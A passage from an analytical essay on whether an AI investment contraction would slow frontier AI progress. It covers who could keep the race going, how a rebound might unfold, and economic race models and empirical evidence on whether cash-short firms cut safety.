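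Research spending at the equipment makers fell steeply. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut its R&D spending from about $3.5 billion in its 2001 financial year to $1.5 billion in 2003. Its revenue also fell by about 60%, so research stayed at roughly 17% of revenue. American companies in all industries cut their research spending by nearly 4% in 2002, which was still the largest one-year fall since official surveys began in 1953.

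Lucent was a large company with a long history, but its customers were the telephone companies whose boom had just ended. Experience and size protect a firm's research only if its income comes from outside the market that is contracting. Nvidia is in a similar position now because it depends on data-centre spending.

The damage also spread to unrelated research. A 2015 study by Richard Townsend, described in a paper he wrote with Howell and others, found that after the crash, venture funds with large holdings in information technology were more likely to stop supporting companies in other fields, such as biotechnology.

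Telecoms companies in the United States roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, but internet use still grew. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main American networks kept roughly doubling each year through 2002. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in mid-2000 to 16% in early 2003 and 42% in early 2006.

Use could grow because the carriers had already laid far more fibre than they needed. They could also send more data through each fibre by adding more colours of light, using equipment developed before the crash. Investors who bought bankrupt networks cheaply could afford to charge less.

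The most advanced equipment fared worse. By 2001 manufacturers were preparing systems that carried 40 gigabits a second on each colour of light, four times the best then in common use. Large carriers didn't install many of them until the second half of the decade. The engineering was difficult, but the carriers also had little reason to buy faster equipment while so much of their fibre was idle. The bust seems to have helped delay adoption of the fastest systems by several years, while the public noticed steady progress. If the same happened in AI, growing numbers of users would be weak evidence that frontier models were still improving at the old pace.

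The comparison has limits. Fibre lasts for decades, but AI chips become outdated within years, so the AI industry could not keep using its old equipment for as long. A glut of fibre also removed the need for faster equipment, whereas a glut of chips might let the surviving labs train larger models.

### Applying these findings to AI

Patents are a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. Labs keep many of their best methods secret and publish others, and a larger training run may need no new invention. In the compute model of AI progress, patents are some evidence of how fast methods improve, but they are almost no evidence about training compute, the input that depends most directly on money. The patent studies are therefore better evidence about who gets to try new ideas than about how fast the best models improve.

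Studies of other industries suggest that a contraction would first hit new labs with unusual approaches and nothing to sell. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic would probably put their remaining money into protecting those stakes. Progress at the frontier might barely slow for a year or two, but fewer people would be testing alternatives to today's methods.

The leading labs don't clearly belong to either group of firms. Under the 15-year rule, Anthropic will count as young until 2041, and it has relied on outside money to grow. But its November 2026 listing makes it more like the start-ups that raised cash just before a recession. Meta, which listed in 2012, also still counts as young, though few companies earn more from their existing products.

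AI labs also spend their research money differently from firms in most industries, where, Martinsson notes, researchers' salaries make up most of R&D. Those firms try to keep research steady even when income falls, because layoffs would lose people they have spent years training, who can take secrets with them. An AI lab's largest cost is compute, which it can cut without losing trained staff or secrets. A lab might therefore cut research spending more sharply than a drug company would, unless its contracts oblige it to keep paying for chips.

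Brown, Martinsson and Petersen compared about 5,300 firms in 32 countries and found that better access to stock-market money was associated with more R&D at small, young firms. The development of credit markets made no difference to R&D and only a modest difference to investment in fixed assets such as buildings. But AI research takes place in data centres, which companies increasingly borrow to build. A credit squeeze like the one in autumn 2026 can therefore slow AI research, though it would not slow most research in the industries these studies cover.

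National research continued through the Depression because of firms in less capital-intensive industries and in places the Depression hit less hard. Frontier AI is less protected because every leading lab needs a great deal of capital, and many rely on the same chipmaker and the same lenders. Hyperscalers are the most likely to keep research going, but if they build fewer data centres to save cash, compute will also grow more slowly.

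## Would the race slow down, or move to other players and resume later?

People who doubt that a market contraction would give safety research more time usually make one of two claims. Some say developers who still have money would take the lead, so the race would slow less during the contraction. Others say the race would pause and then rebound, with faster-than-usual progress after funding returned, so that dangerous capabilities would arrive about when they would have anyway.

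### How good a replacement has to be

Suppose the leading labs progress at a fraction f of their usual pace for L months. If nobody overtakes them, they end up L(1 − f) months behind schedule. A follower starts b months behind them and keeps up a fraction h of their old pace. By the end of the contraction it is L(1 − h) + b months behind the leaders' original schedule. The frontier is wherever the better of the two has got to, so the delay is the smaller of these:

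L(1 − f) and L(1 − h) + b

If the leaders run at half pace for two years, they end up 12 months behind where they would otherwise have been. The table gives the delay at the frontier for two sizes of gap between leaders and followers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

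| Follower's pace, compared with the leaders' old pace | Follower starts 7 months behind | Follower starts 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 9.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 12 months |

A follower that starts seven months behind and keeps up the leaders' old pace overtakes them after 14 months. The frontier still ends up seven months late, because the follower's first seven months of progress only bring it to where the leaders started. If the follower moves at less than about 79% of that pace, it doesn't overtake the leaders within the two years, and the delay is the full 12 months.

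The race would move to other developers without slowing only if the new leader started level with the old leaders and advanced as fast as they had. Many developers could catch up, but it is much less clear how many could then keep up the old pace with nobody ahead of them.

### Companies with their own cash

The hyperscalers come closest. Google already builds frontier models and funds much of that work from advertising, so its gap is close to zero. Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, and either could take over a lab that ran out of money. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper by Bego (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, suggests that established companies could come out of a crash with fewer competitors and a large supply of cheap infrastructure, intellectual property and staff.

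The biggest companies could still raise money during the autumn sell-off. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported that in the last week of October alone, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity, and Elon Musk said SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, expected hyperscalers to keep their access to finance and continue spending. But if Meta has to raise $95 billion from shareholders, it no longer funds itself entirely from its own cash, so a long contraction could affect it too.

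Taking over a lab would give the buyer a one-time jump in compute. If two labs of equal size merged, the combined lab would have twice the compute of either. A lab whose compute quadruples every year doubles it in six months anyway, so the merger would provide about six months of growth, plus any compute freed by no longer running the same experiments twice. After that, progress depends on how quickly the owner adds chips.

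A hyperscaler could also give its own lab more of the chips it now rents to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used at most a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so one or two labs could keep growing at their previous rate for a year or so, though the hyperscalers would lose cloud revenue. After that, growth at that rate would require building more compute. In Ma's figures, capital spending by five big companies is nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Even without a contraction, flat spending from 2027 would slow the growth of compute.

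Gil Luria, the analyst who thought hyperscalers could profit from a slowdown, told Roytburg that they would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Hyperscalers could therefore probably match the old pace for the first year of a contraction. If the contraction lasted longer, whether they continued to do so would depend on whether their shareholders wanted them to.

### Followers with nobody to follow

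In September 2026, after the heads of leading labs called for a slowdown, the analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the extra time to catch up.

Ives had in mind a voluntary slowdown by the leaders, with everyone else as well funded as before. In a contraction, most followers would lose funding too, many of them before the leaders did, because investors tend to protect the companies they already own. Meta is the main exception. Its capital spending is so large that it is shorter on results than on compute, and it could plausibly take the lead if it used its chips better.

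Most other followers have far less compute and depend on the leaders' work to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete: finding better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, or training on their models' output (distillation). Copying and distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier, but it needs to develop its own methods to move ahead of the leaders.

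AI developers can copy a leader's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower that learned a leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI), still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying gave them everything they needed.

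Distillation probably helps more. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs across a broad range of skills several-fold, but not tenfold.

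It is less optimistic about followers inventing better methods. A shortage of compute pushes them to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced some good ones. But testing a new method takes compute, and some methods save more in larger training runs. The leaders also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Google or OpenAI developed the transformer (the design behind today's language models), modern scaling laws and reasoning models, and both had plenty of compute.

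A rough calculation suggests how much help followers get. If compute grows fourfold a year, having a tenth as much is equivalent to being about 20 months behind. Chinese models trail by seven months on average. The 13-month difference is equivalent to about 4.5 times as much compute, which is consistent with the several-fold saving from distillation. The comparison is loose, since the best Chinese models don't all come from the poorest labs, and part of the saving comes from their own good engineering. But any part that comes from studying American models would shrink as a follower caught up.

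No Chinese lab has yet held the lead for long. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead found that the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that the United States and China had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). DeepSeek's R1 was one of the models that briefly matched the best American system. But R1 was a reasoning model, an approach OpenAI had demonstrated about four months earlier, and catching up with a known approach is easier than finding a new one.

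### Chinese labs and state money

Chatham House argued in December 2025 that a burst bubble would hurt China less than the United States, because state investment and subsidies fund Chinese AI alongside private capital. A government can keep paying for years without expecting a profit, and by Bego's figures, around $56 billion of the roughly $98 billion invested in AI in China in 2025 came from the government.

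Bego's argument is mostly about who would sell the most AI. It separates the race to build the most capable models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Bego argues that a crash would shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheap open ones, and that China is better placed in the races for adoption and use. If an Indonesian bank replaces an American model with a cheaper Chinese one, China gains revenue and influence. The sale advances the frontier only if the Chinese developer spends that revenue on more capable models.

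Keeping frontier AI development at its old pace would cost the Chinese state far more than it spends now. The whole $98 billion was less than half of Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026. Doubling the government's contribution would add $56 billion, about 7% of what the five biggest American spenders plan for the year. Export controls also limit how many advanced chips the money could buy. A crash might lead Washington to loosen the controls, since Nvidia would have unsold chips and more reason to lobby for licences, but Chatham House expected that Washington might instead tighten them to protect its lead.

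Ives also pointed out that China wasn't slowing down, and that Z.AI had just raised $5 billion. That money came from investors, not the state. *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (Wu, Reuters, 2026) reported that about $2 billion came from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. According to the article, Z.AI planned to spend about 60% of the total, or roughly $3 billion, on its next models and a self-training system. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every two months in the first half of the year.

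Z.AI's shares had already fallen 75%, from a peak of HK$2,980 in June to a close of HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). News of the fundraising alone sent them down by as much as 10.5% in a day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026). Chinese labs are clearly exposed to markets too, but Z.AI still raised the money, so even a 75% fall need not cut off a lab's funding.

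Chatham House concedes that China is "not watertight from shocks". An American recession would reduce Chinese exports and so the incomes of the shoppers and merchants who provide much of Alibaba's and Tencent's revenue. Worried lenders in Hong Kong would charge Chinese labs more to borrow, as lenders in New York did with neoclouds. Chinese labs would also have fewer new American models to learn from. American labs short of money might charge more for their existing models or keep the best for selected customers.

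How much that would hurt is disputed. In September 2026 OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a large scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). American agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, and Anthropic has attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole. China's commerce ministry says the American government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

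Chinese labs were still close behind in October. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, and that a DeepSeek model came second in a separate cybersecurity evaluation. These results suggest that b in the formula is small. They are poor evidence about h, because American models were still improving and Moonshot could study them.

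In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese labs was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It was much less sure about the longer run, when China might make enough advanced chips of its own. Its forecast assumed that American companies would keep building. If they stopped for two years, Chinese labs could probably close most of the gap, but on present evidence they would struggle to keep up the old pace after that.

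### Defence and sovereign AI programmes

Governments might also pay for frontier AI if investors stopped. Bego argues that AI companies could come to seem too big to fail for strategic reasons, and that governments might take over some of the infrastructure spending. The American government has a motive to do so, because it is worried about China.

So far, defence funding is much too small to replace commercial spending on AI. Private investment in all defence technology, including drones and much else with no link to frontier models, passed $48 billion in 2025. That is only about 6% of what the five big spenders plan to spend in 2026. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, $200 million pays for about four days of compute.

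A large enough rescue would take hundreds of billions of dollars of public money. The US government can borrow that much, and if it did, labs might keep up most of their old pace. But Congress would have to approve a rescue of AI companies soon after voters had backed limits on data centres. The nearest thing to a precedent is Project Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan that President Trump announced with OpenAI in January 2025. Its backers promised private money, and by April 2026 Bego described the commitment as apparently dormant.

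Defence contracts would also change what the labs worked on. Chatham House expects companies under financial pressure to move towards autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. Bego notes that many military uses of AI rely on mature systems that need little of the current data-centre build-out, so investors who lost confidence in large language models might put money into defence without funding larger models.

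Outside the United States and China, many governments want sovereign AI, systems that no foreign company or government can switch off. They are willing to pay what Bego calls a "sovereignty premium" for products that are good enough but not the best. But their resources are modest. American companies attracted about 75% of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, while companies in the European Union got 6%. The largest European example Bego gives is chip-equipment maker ASML's €1.3 billion investment in the French lab Mistral, enough to pay for about a month of Anthropic's compute.

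A crash would help these programmes in some ways. Countries that had built little would own fewer loss-making data centres. They could buy existing ones cheaply and hire engineers whom American labs had laid off. Bego calls this a "second-mover advantage".

Many sovereign projects also start from open-weight models that others trained. *Thomson* (2026), a report on one such project, argues that this dependence matters less and less after a few rounds of further training. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that a group that builds on successive outside releases could reach a "dead end" if those releases stop, because the weights alone don't let it rebuild a model with different data or a different design. *Thomson* also assumes that larger initial training runs no longer bring large gains. If that is wrong, a sovereign lab could keep improving an old model for years and still fall further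 behind developers who train new ones.

### How a rebound would work

If no other players take over, progress might still speed up when investors return. A lab normally waits about two years between raising money and training on new chips. After a slump, it might be able to rent chips within weeks instead, because failed start-ups and overbuilt neoclouds would have left some idle or doing work of little value.

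Buildings and power would also be easier to get. A half-finished data centre with a permit and a grid connection is already past the slowest part of the process, and whoever buys it from a bankrupt owner at a third of its cost needs less revenue to make a profit.

Research would also have continued on a smaller scale. A lab that returns to large training runs after two years can use what researchers learned in the meantime, including methods that companies couldn't afford to try at full size.

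The equation for algorithmic progress gives another reason to expect some catching up. In it, percentage gains shrink as methods get better, and a slump leaves methods worse than they would have been. If compute for experiments then returns to the path it was on before the slump, methods improve faster than they would have at that date without the slump, and catch up over time, because the ideas missed during the slump are still there to find.

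Methods catch up only if compute returns to its old path. If compute resumes its old growth rate from a lower level, methods also settle on a lower path and the delay is permanent.

A lab whose compute normally quadruples every year would have to grow it eightfold in the first year after the slump to make up six months of lost growth. There might be enough chips, because the leading labs use a small share of the world's stock. But the chips' owners would have to drop other customers, and rents would rise quickly once several labs wanted the same chips.

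### What would hold a rebound back

Old chips lose value fast. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much performance after two years and about 2.9 times as much after four. Bego therefore expects leftover AI hardware to be less useful than what was left over from the dot-com crash. By 2031, an idle chip from 2026 might not be worth the electricity needed to run it. If chipmakers lost orders for two years, they would probably postpone new factories, so the supply of newer chips couldn't rise quickly when demand returned.

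Few people know how to run a very large training job, and much of what they know isn't written down. Chatham House expects layoffs of highly skilled staff in a crash, and Bego expects smaller companies, governments and armed forces to hire some of them. That would help followers catch up, but a leading lab that had broken up its training team would need time to build another.

Investors may take much longer to come back than engineers. The Nasdaq Composite didn't regain its March 2000 peak until 2015, and DARPA stayed out of large-scale speech research for about eight years. But buyers returned to AI shares within weeks of the November 2026 sell-off. The delay would depend heavily on the cause. Investors frightened by interest rates can return when rates fall, while those who lost money because AI companies never earned enough would probably want to see profits first.

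### What half a rebound leaves

If labs work at half their usual pace for 24 months, they fall 12 months behind. If funding then returns and they work at one and a half times their usual pace for 12 months, they recover six of those months. They are still six months behind when they go back to their usual pace.

Only the later milestones benefit from the recovery, so the size of the delay depends on when a capability was due:

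| Due without the contraction | Arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Month 21 | Month 30 | 9 months |
| Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Month 48 | Month 54 | 6 months |

The rebound would come too late to speed up the arrival of a dangerous capability that was a year away when the contraction began. If the capability was two and a half years away, the rebound would cancel half the delay, and progress would be unusually fast just before the capability arrived. Time horizons that normally double every four months would double about every 2.7 months during the rebound.

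To detect a rebound, one would compare the rate of progress after funding returned with the rate before the contraction. If the doubling time went from four months to eight and then back to four, progress would have returned to its earlier speed without making up the lost time. A doubling time clearly below four months would suggest a rebound, as would the best models returning to the trend line from before the contraction.

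Two other things could look like a rebound. Labs might finish models during the slump and release them in a burst when customers returned, so training dates would be better evidence of when the work was done than release dates. AI systems that do more and more AI research could also speed up progress, even without leftover chips. A rebound should slow to the old rate of progress once labs have used up the spare hardware and untried methods, whereas progress from automated research should keep accelerating.

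### A milder slowdown might make the boom last longer

Some investors welcome a modest loss of momentum. Yardeni listed financial, physical and political limits on AI investment in October 2026 and called them "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". If money is harder to get, companies choose their projects more carefully and are less likely to build far too much. The consultancy Oxford Economics said in Ma's article that a slower build-out would ease inflation and reduce some of the pressure on long-term interest rates through the end of the decade. Lower rates would make the remaining projects cheaper to finance.

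Yardeni was advising people on when to buy shares, and he didn't estimate the effect on AI capabilities. But his argument matters to anyone who hopes a contraction will give safety research more time, because a small contraction now could prevent a large one later. If progress ran 10% slower for five years, capabilities due at the end would arrive six months late, the same delay as in the example of a two-year slump and half a rebound. A gentle slowdown would also leave fewer idle chips for a rebound.

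But the timing differs. After two years, the gentle slowdown would have delayed the frontier by only about two months, compared with 12 in the slump. So someone who expects dangerous capabilities by 2028 should hope for very different market conditions from someone who expects them in the 2030s.

### Would an agreement to go slower become easier?

In September 2026 the heads of rival labs agreed that development should slow, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) stressed that slowing down would be harder than agreeing to it. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* why the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A contraction would change both the number of competitors and the gaps between them.

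Having fewer competitors should make it easier to agree to slow down. In Luria's view, either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow, so one refusal is enough to wreck an agreement. If each developer had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all would agree about 33% of the time with five developers and 51% with three. Real decisions aren't independent, since a company is more likely to sign if its rivals have. A smaller group is also easier to inspect. A crash that left frontier AI to Google, Microsoft and Meta would reduce the number of competitors. If it led ten governments to start sovereign programmes, the number could rise again, although few of those programmes would reach the frontier. Bego also expects a world of competing national systems to be more distrustful.

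The effect of a closer race is harder to predict. A country that is behind suspects that any pause would lock in its disadvantage. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said that American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop both aimed to contain China. They would have less reason to think so if Chinese labs caught up, but American politicians would then have more to fear from a pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson already said in September that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Formal models of races address how a closer race would change the risks each company takes.

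Before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi that month, experts doubted that the two would agree to slow AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, described both leaders as apparently uninterested in the idea and possibly hostile to it. A contraction would make agreeing easier, because a lab that can't afford its next large training run gives up little by promising not to start one. Once investors return, keeping that promise means forgoing a run the lab could afford. An agreement reached in a slump would therefore need inspections in place before funding returned, while the idle chips were still easy to count.

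## Would companies short of money take more risks or fewer?

A contraction could slow the race and still make it more dangerous if labs cut safety spending more deeply than capabilities spending. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on making its models more capable and $1 billion on making them safe, and a contraction cuts those sums to $6 billion and $300 million. The lab reaches a dangerous capability later, but it may be less prepared because safety's share of its budget has fallen from about 9% to 5%. Economists have built several models of how competing firms choose between capability and safety, and there is some evidence from other industries about what firms do when they run short of cash.

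### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm, whichever firm causes it.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to cause a catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources can make it safer. Above that number, extra resources make it more dangerous, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda told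 the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region".

A small illustrative model, with equations that are not the paper's own, shows how such a threshold can arise. Its symbols are:

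- N is the number of firms.
- R is each firm's resources, measured as its yearly chance of reaching AGI if it spent everything on speed.
- y is the share a firm spends on speed. To keep the algebra simple, y is also the chance of catastrophe if that firm gets there first.
- P is the prize for the winner if there is no catastrophe, and L is what a catastrophe costs each firm.
- ρ (rho) is the yearly discount rate, which makes later gains and losses count for less.

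Firm i's expected payoff, where j stands for each firm in a sum, is:

[R yᵢ((1 − yᵢ)P − yᵢL) − Σ(j≠i) R yⱼ²L] / (ρ + Σ R yⱼ)

The first term on top is what the firm gains or loses each year from the chance of winning, and the second is its expected loss from catastrophes that rivals cause. If all firms choose the same share and none can do better by changing it, y solves:

ρ[P − 2(P + L)y] + R y[(N − 1)P(1 − y) − N(P + L)y] = 0

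If the prize and the loss are equal, the first bracket is zero at y = 25%, the share a firm would choose if it had no rivals to worry about. The second bracket is zero at 20% with two firms, 25% with three and 29% with five. R multiplies this second bracket, so when money is plentiful the share moves towards the value that makes the bracket zero, and when money is scarce it moves back towards 25%.

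With two firms, having less money raises the risk, because both want AGI to arrive and skimp on safety to get it sooner when it is a long way off. With five firms, having less money lowers the risk, because a rival is less likely to win soon and each firm has less reason to rush. The effect reverses at N = 2 + P/L firms, which is three when the prize (P) equals the loss (L). At that number, the average firm's expected gain from AGI is zero.

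### Changing one thing at a time

The table applies this model to a contraction. It uses a discount rate of 10% and starts with five firms, each of which would take 2.5 years on average to reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. All these inputs are invented.

| Case | Average time to AGI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms | 1.8 years | 27.8% |
| Five firms, half the money each | 3.7 years | 27.3% |
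| Five firms, half the prize | 2.5 years | 19.8% |
| Two firms left, same money each | 5.6 years | 22.4% |
| Two firms left, sharing all the money | 2.3 years | 21.4% |
| Two firms left, half the money each | 10.8 years | 23.2% |

In the model, halving companies' funding roughly doubles the length of the race but moves the risk up or down by less than one percentage point. The size of the prize and the number of firms affect the risk more. But the model probably understates the danger of losing funding, because it assumes that only safety's share of the budget matters. If a lab needs a fixed amount of testing to find a dangerous flaw and its budget is halved, it can afford only half as many tests at the same share.

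Whether a contraction shrinks the prize for building AGI first depends on why investors sell. If they no longer believe AI will earn much, firms may also expect to win less. But if investors sell because interest rates have risen, AGI could be worth as much to the winner as before.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan finds much larger effects. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so going slower can itself make AI safer.

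A lab accepts another month of delay only if slowing the whole industry by a month would reduce the total hazard by at least:

N × d + k × (N − 1) × w

Here d is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), k measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075), and w is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner (50%). With three labs, the minimum is about 8.3% a month, and nearly all of it comes from the contest for the prize.

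In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two labs take 27.7 months with a 53% chance, and four take 14.6 months with an 81% chance. Gan calculates that halving k would give three labs 29.4 months and a 49% chance. Halving the winner's share has the same effect in the formula.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these results aren't forecasts. The comparison between two and three labs also assumes that the remaining labs don't get the failed lab's chips, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a fixed pool of resources moves between firms. Consolidation and a smaller prize lower the risk in both models.

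A credit squeeze may also raise the discount rate, since a company that borrows at 10% has more reason to want revenue soon than one that borrows at 5%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that face disaster if their AI gets too far ahead of safety. In the model, a lower discount rate makes it easier for the firms to hold back together. More expensive borrowing should therefore favour racing, though perhaps only slightly. In Gan's formula, doubling the discount rate raises the three-lab minimum only from about 8.3% to 9%.

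Whether having fewer firms helps depends on the model. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), written before Polborn co-wrote the Chicago study, finds that danger appears once there are two competitors and that further players make everyone less reckless. A smaller prize seems to help more dependably. *Racing to Ruin* concludes that when the profit from scaling is small compared with the risk, a firm wants to stop if its rival does. An agreement then only has to assure each firm that the other will stop.

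### What rivals know about each other

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows that risk also depends on what teams know about each other's progress. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does and 0 if there is a disaster, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

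If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then:

1 − μ/(en)

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls when teams differ greatly in ability, because cutting corners then matters less. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when the second-placed team is close behind.

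Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

| What teams know | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 67% |

The last column is one way to represent lost funding. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. If a contraction halves every team's capability but precautions still slow teams by as much as before, cutting corners becomes relatively more valuable. When teams know at least their own capability, this effect roughly cancels the benefit of going from five teams to two. The interpretation is debatable because Armstrong and colleagues thought μ depended largely on the technology itself.

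In this model, enmity (e) is the variable closest to the size of the prize. With five teams that know nothing about any team's capabilities, and μ at 2, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

When teams know their own capabilities and both μ and e are low, making everyone's capability public can reduce the risk. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) suggests that public knowledge can help when winning is less decisive.

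The Chicago model and *Racing to the Precipice* both take each competitor's resources as given and end the race at a single event. Real labs earn revenue during the race, share some safety findings and can cause smaller accidents before anyone builds AGI. They can also go bankrupt, which matters a great deal in a contraction.

Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company $4 billion but carry a 10% chance of an accident costing $50 billion. A company worth $100 billion has an expected loss of $5 billion, which is more than it would earn, so it waits. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 billion and it releases the model early.

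### What happens to workplace safety when cash runs short

Workplace injury records show how firms behave when money is tight. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched official American injury data from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts, using a main sample of 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms. Within the same workplaces over time, a typical increase in a firm's debt relative to its assets (one standard deviation) was followed the next year by a 5.6% rise in the injury rate and a 6.5% rise in injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

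Debt could be a sign of some other problem, such as bad management. To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones:

| Event | Who was affected | Effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Firms that had earned profits abroad | 8.7% fewer after a gain |
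| The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Firms with a lot of debt about to fall due | 11.9% more after a loss |
| Oil price swings from 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil sites of firms that also produced oil | 8.4% fewer after a gain |

These percentages are extrapolated from smaller events. In the credit freeze, the affected firms had extra debt falling due worth about 4.5% of their assets, and their injury rate rose by roughly 3% relative to the others. That test is the least reliable of the three, because the two groups differed before the freeze and their injury rates were already following different trends. The result mostly held when the researchers matched workplaces on one characteristic at a time. The oil test involved only 19 affected firms. But the three events hit largely different firms, and the results all point in the same direction.

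The effects are modest, so a shortage of cash seems to make firms only somewhat less careful. AI safety might suffer more than workplace safety does. A firm bears much of the cost of its workers' injuries through higher wages, insurance and lost production, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be outsiders. Serious accidents are also rare, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that this makes it hard to convince investors of the benefits of preventing them. They cite other studies in which product recalls were more common at firms with more debt, and serious accidents at airlines with lower profit margins.

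Safety can also worsen when business is good, as Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, a study of American metal mines. They combined mine-level injury and inspection records with three decades of quarterly world prices for 16 metals. When a metal's price rose by 1%, mines that produced it increased working hours by 0.33%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and safety violations rose by 0.13%. When metal is worth more, a mine gives up more revenue for each hour of production it loses to training or maintenance.

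They then looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the prices of those other metals rose, injuries at the first mine fell. The parent had more cash, but the first mine's own output was worth no more than before.

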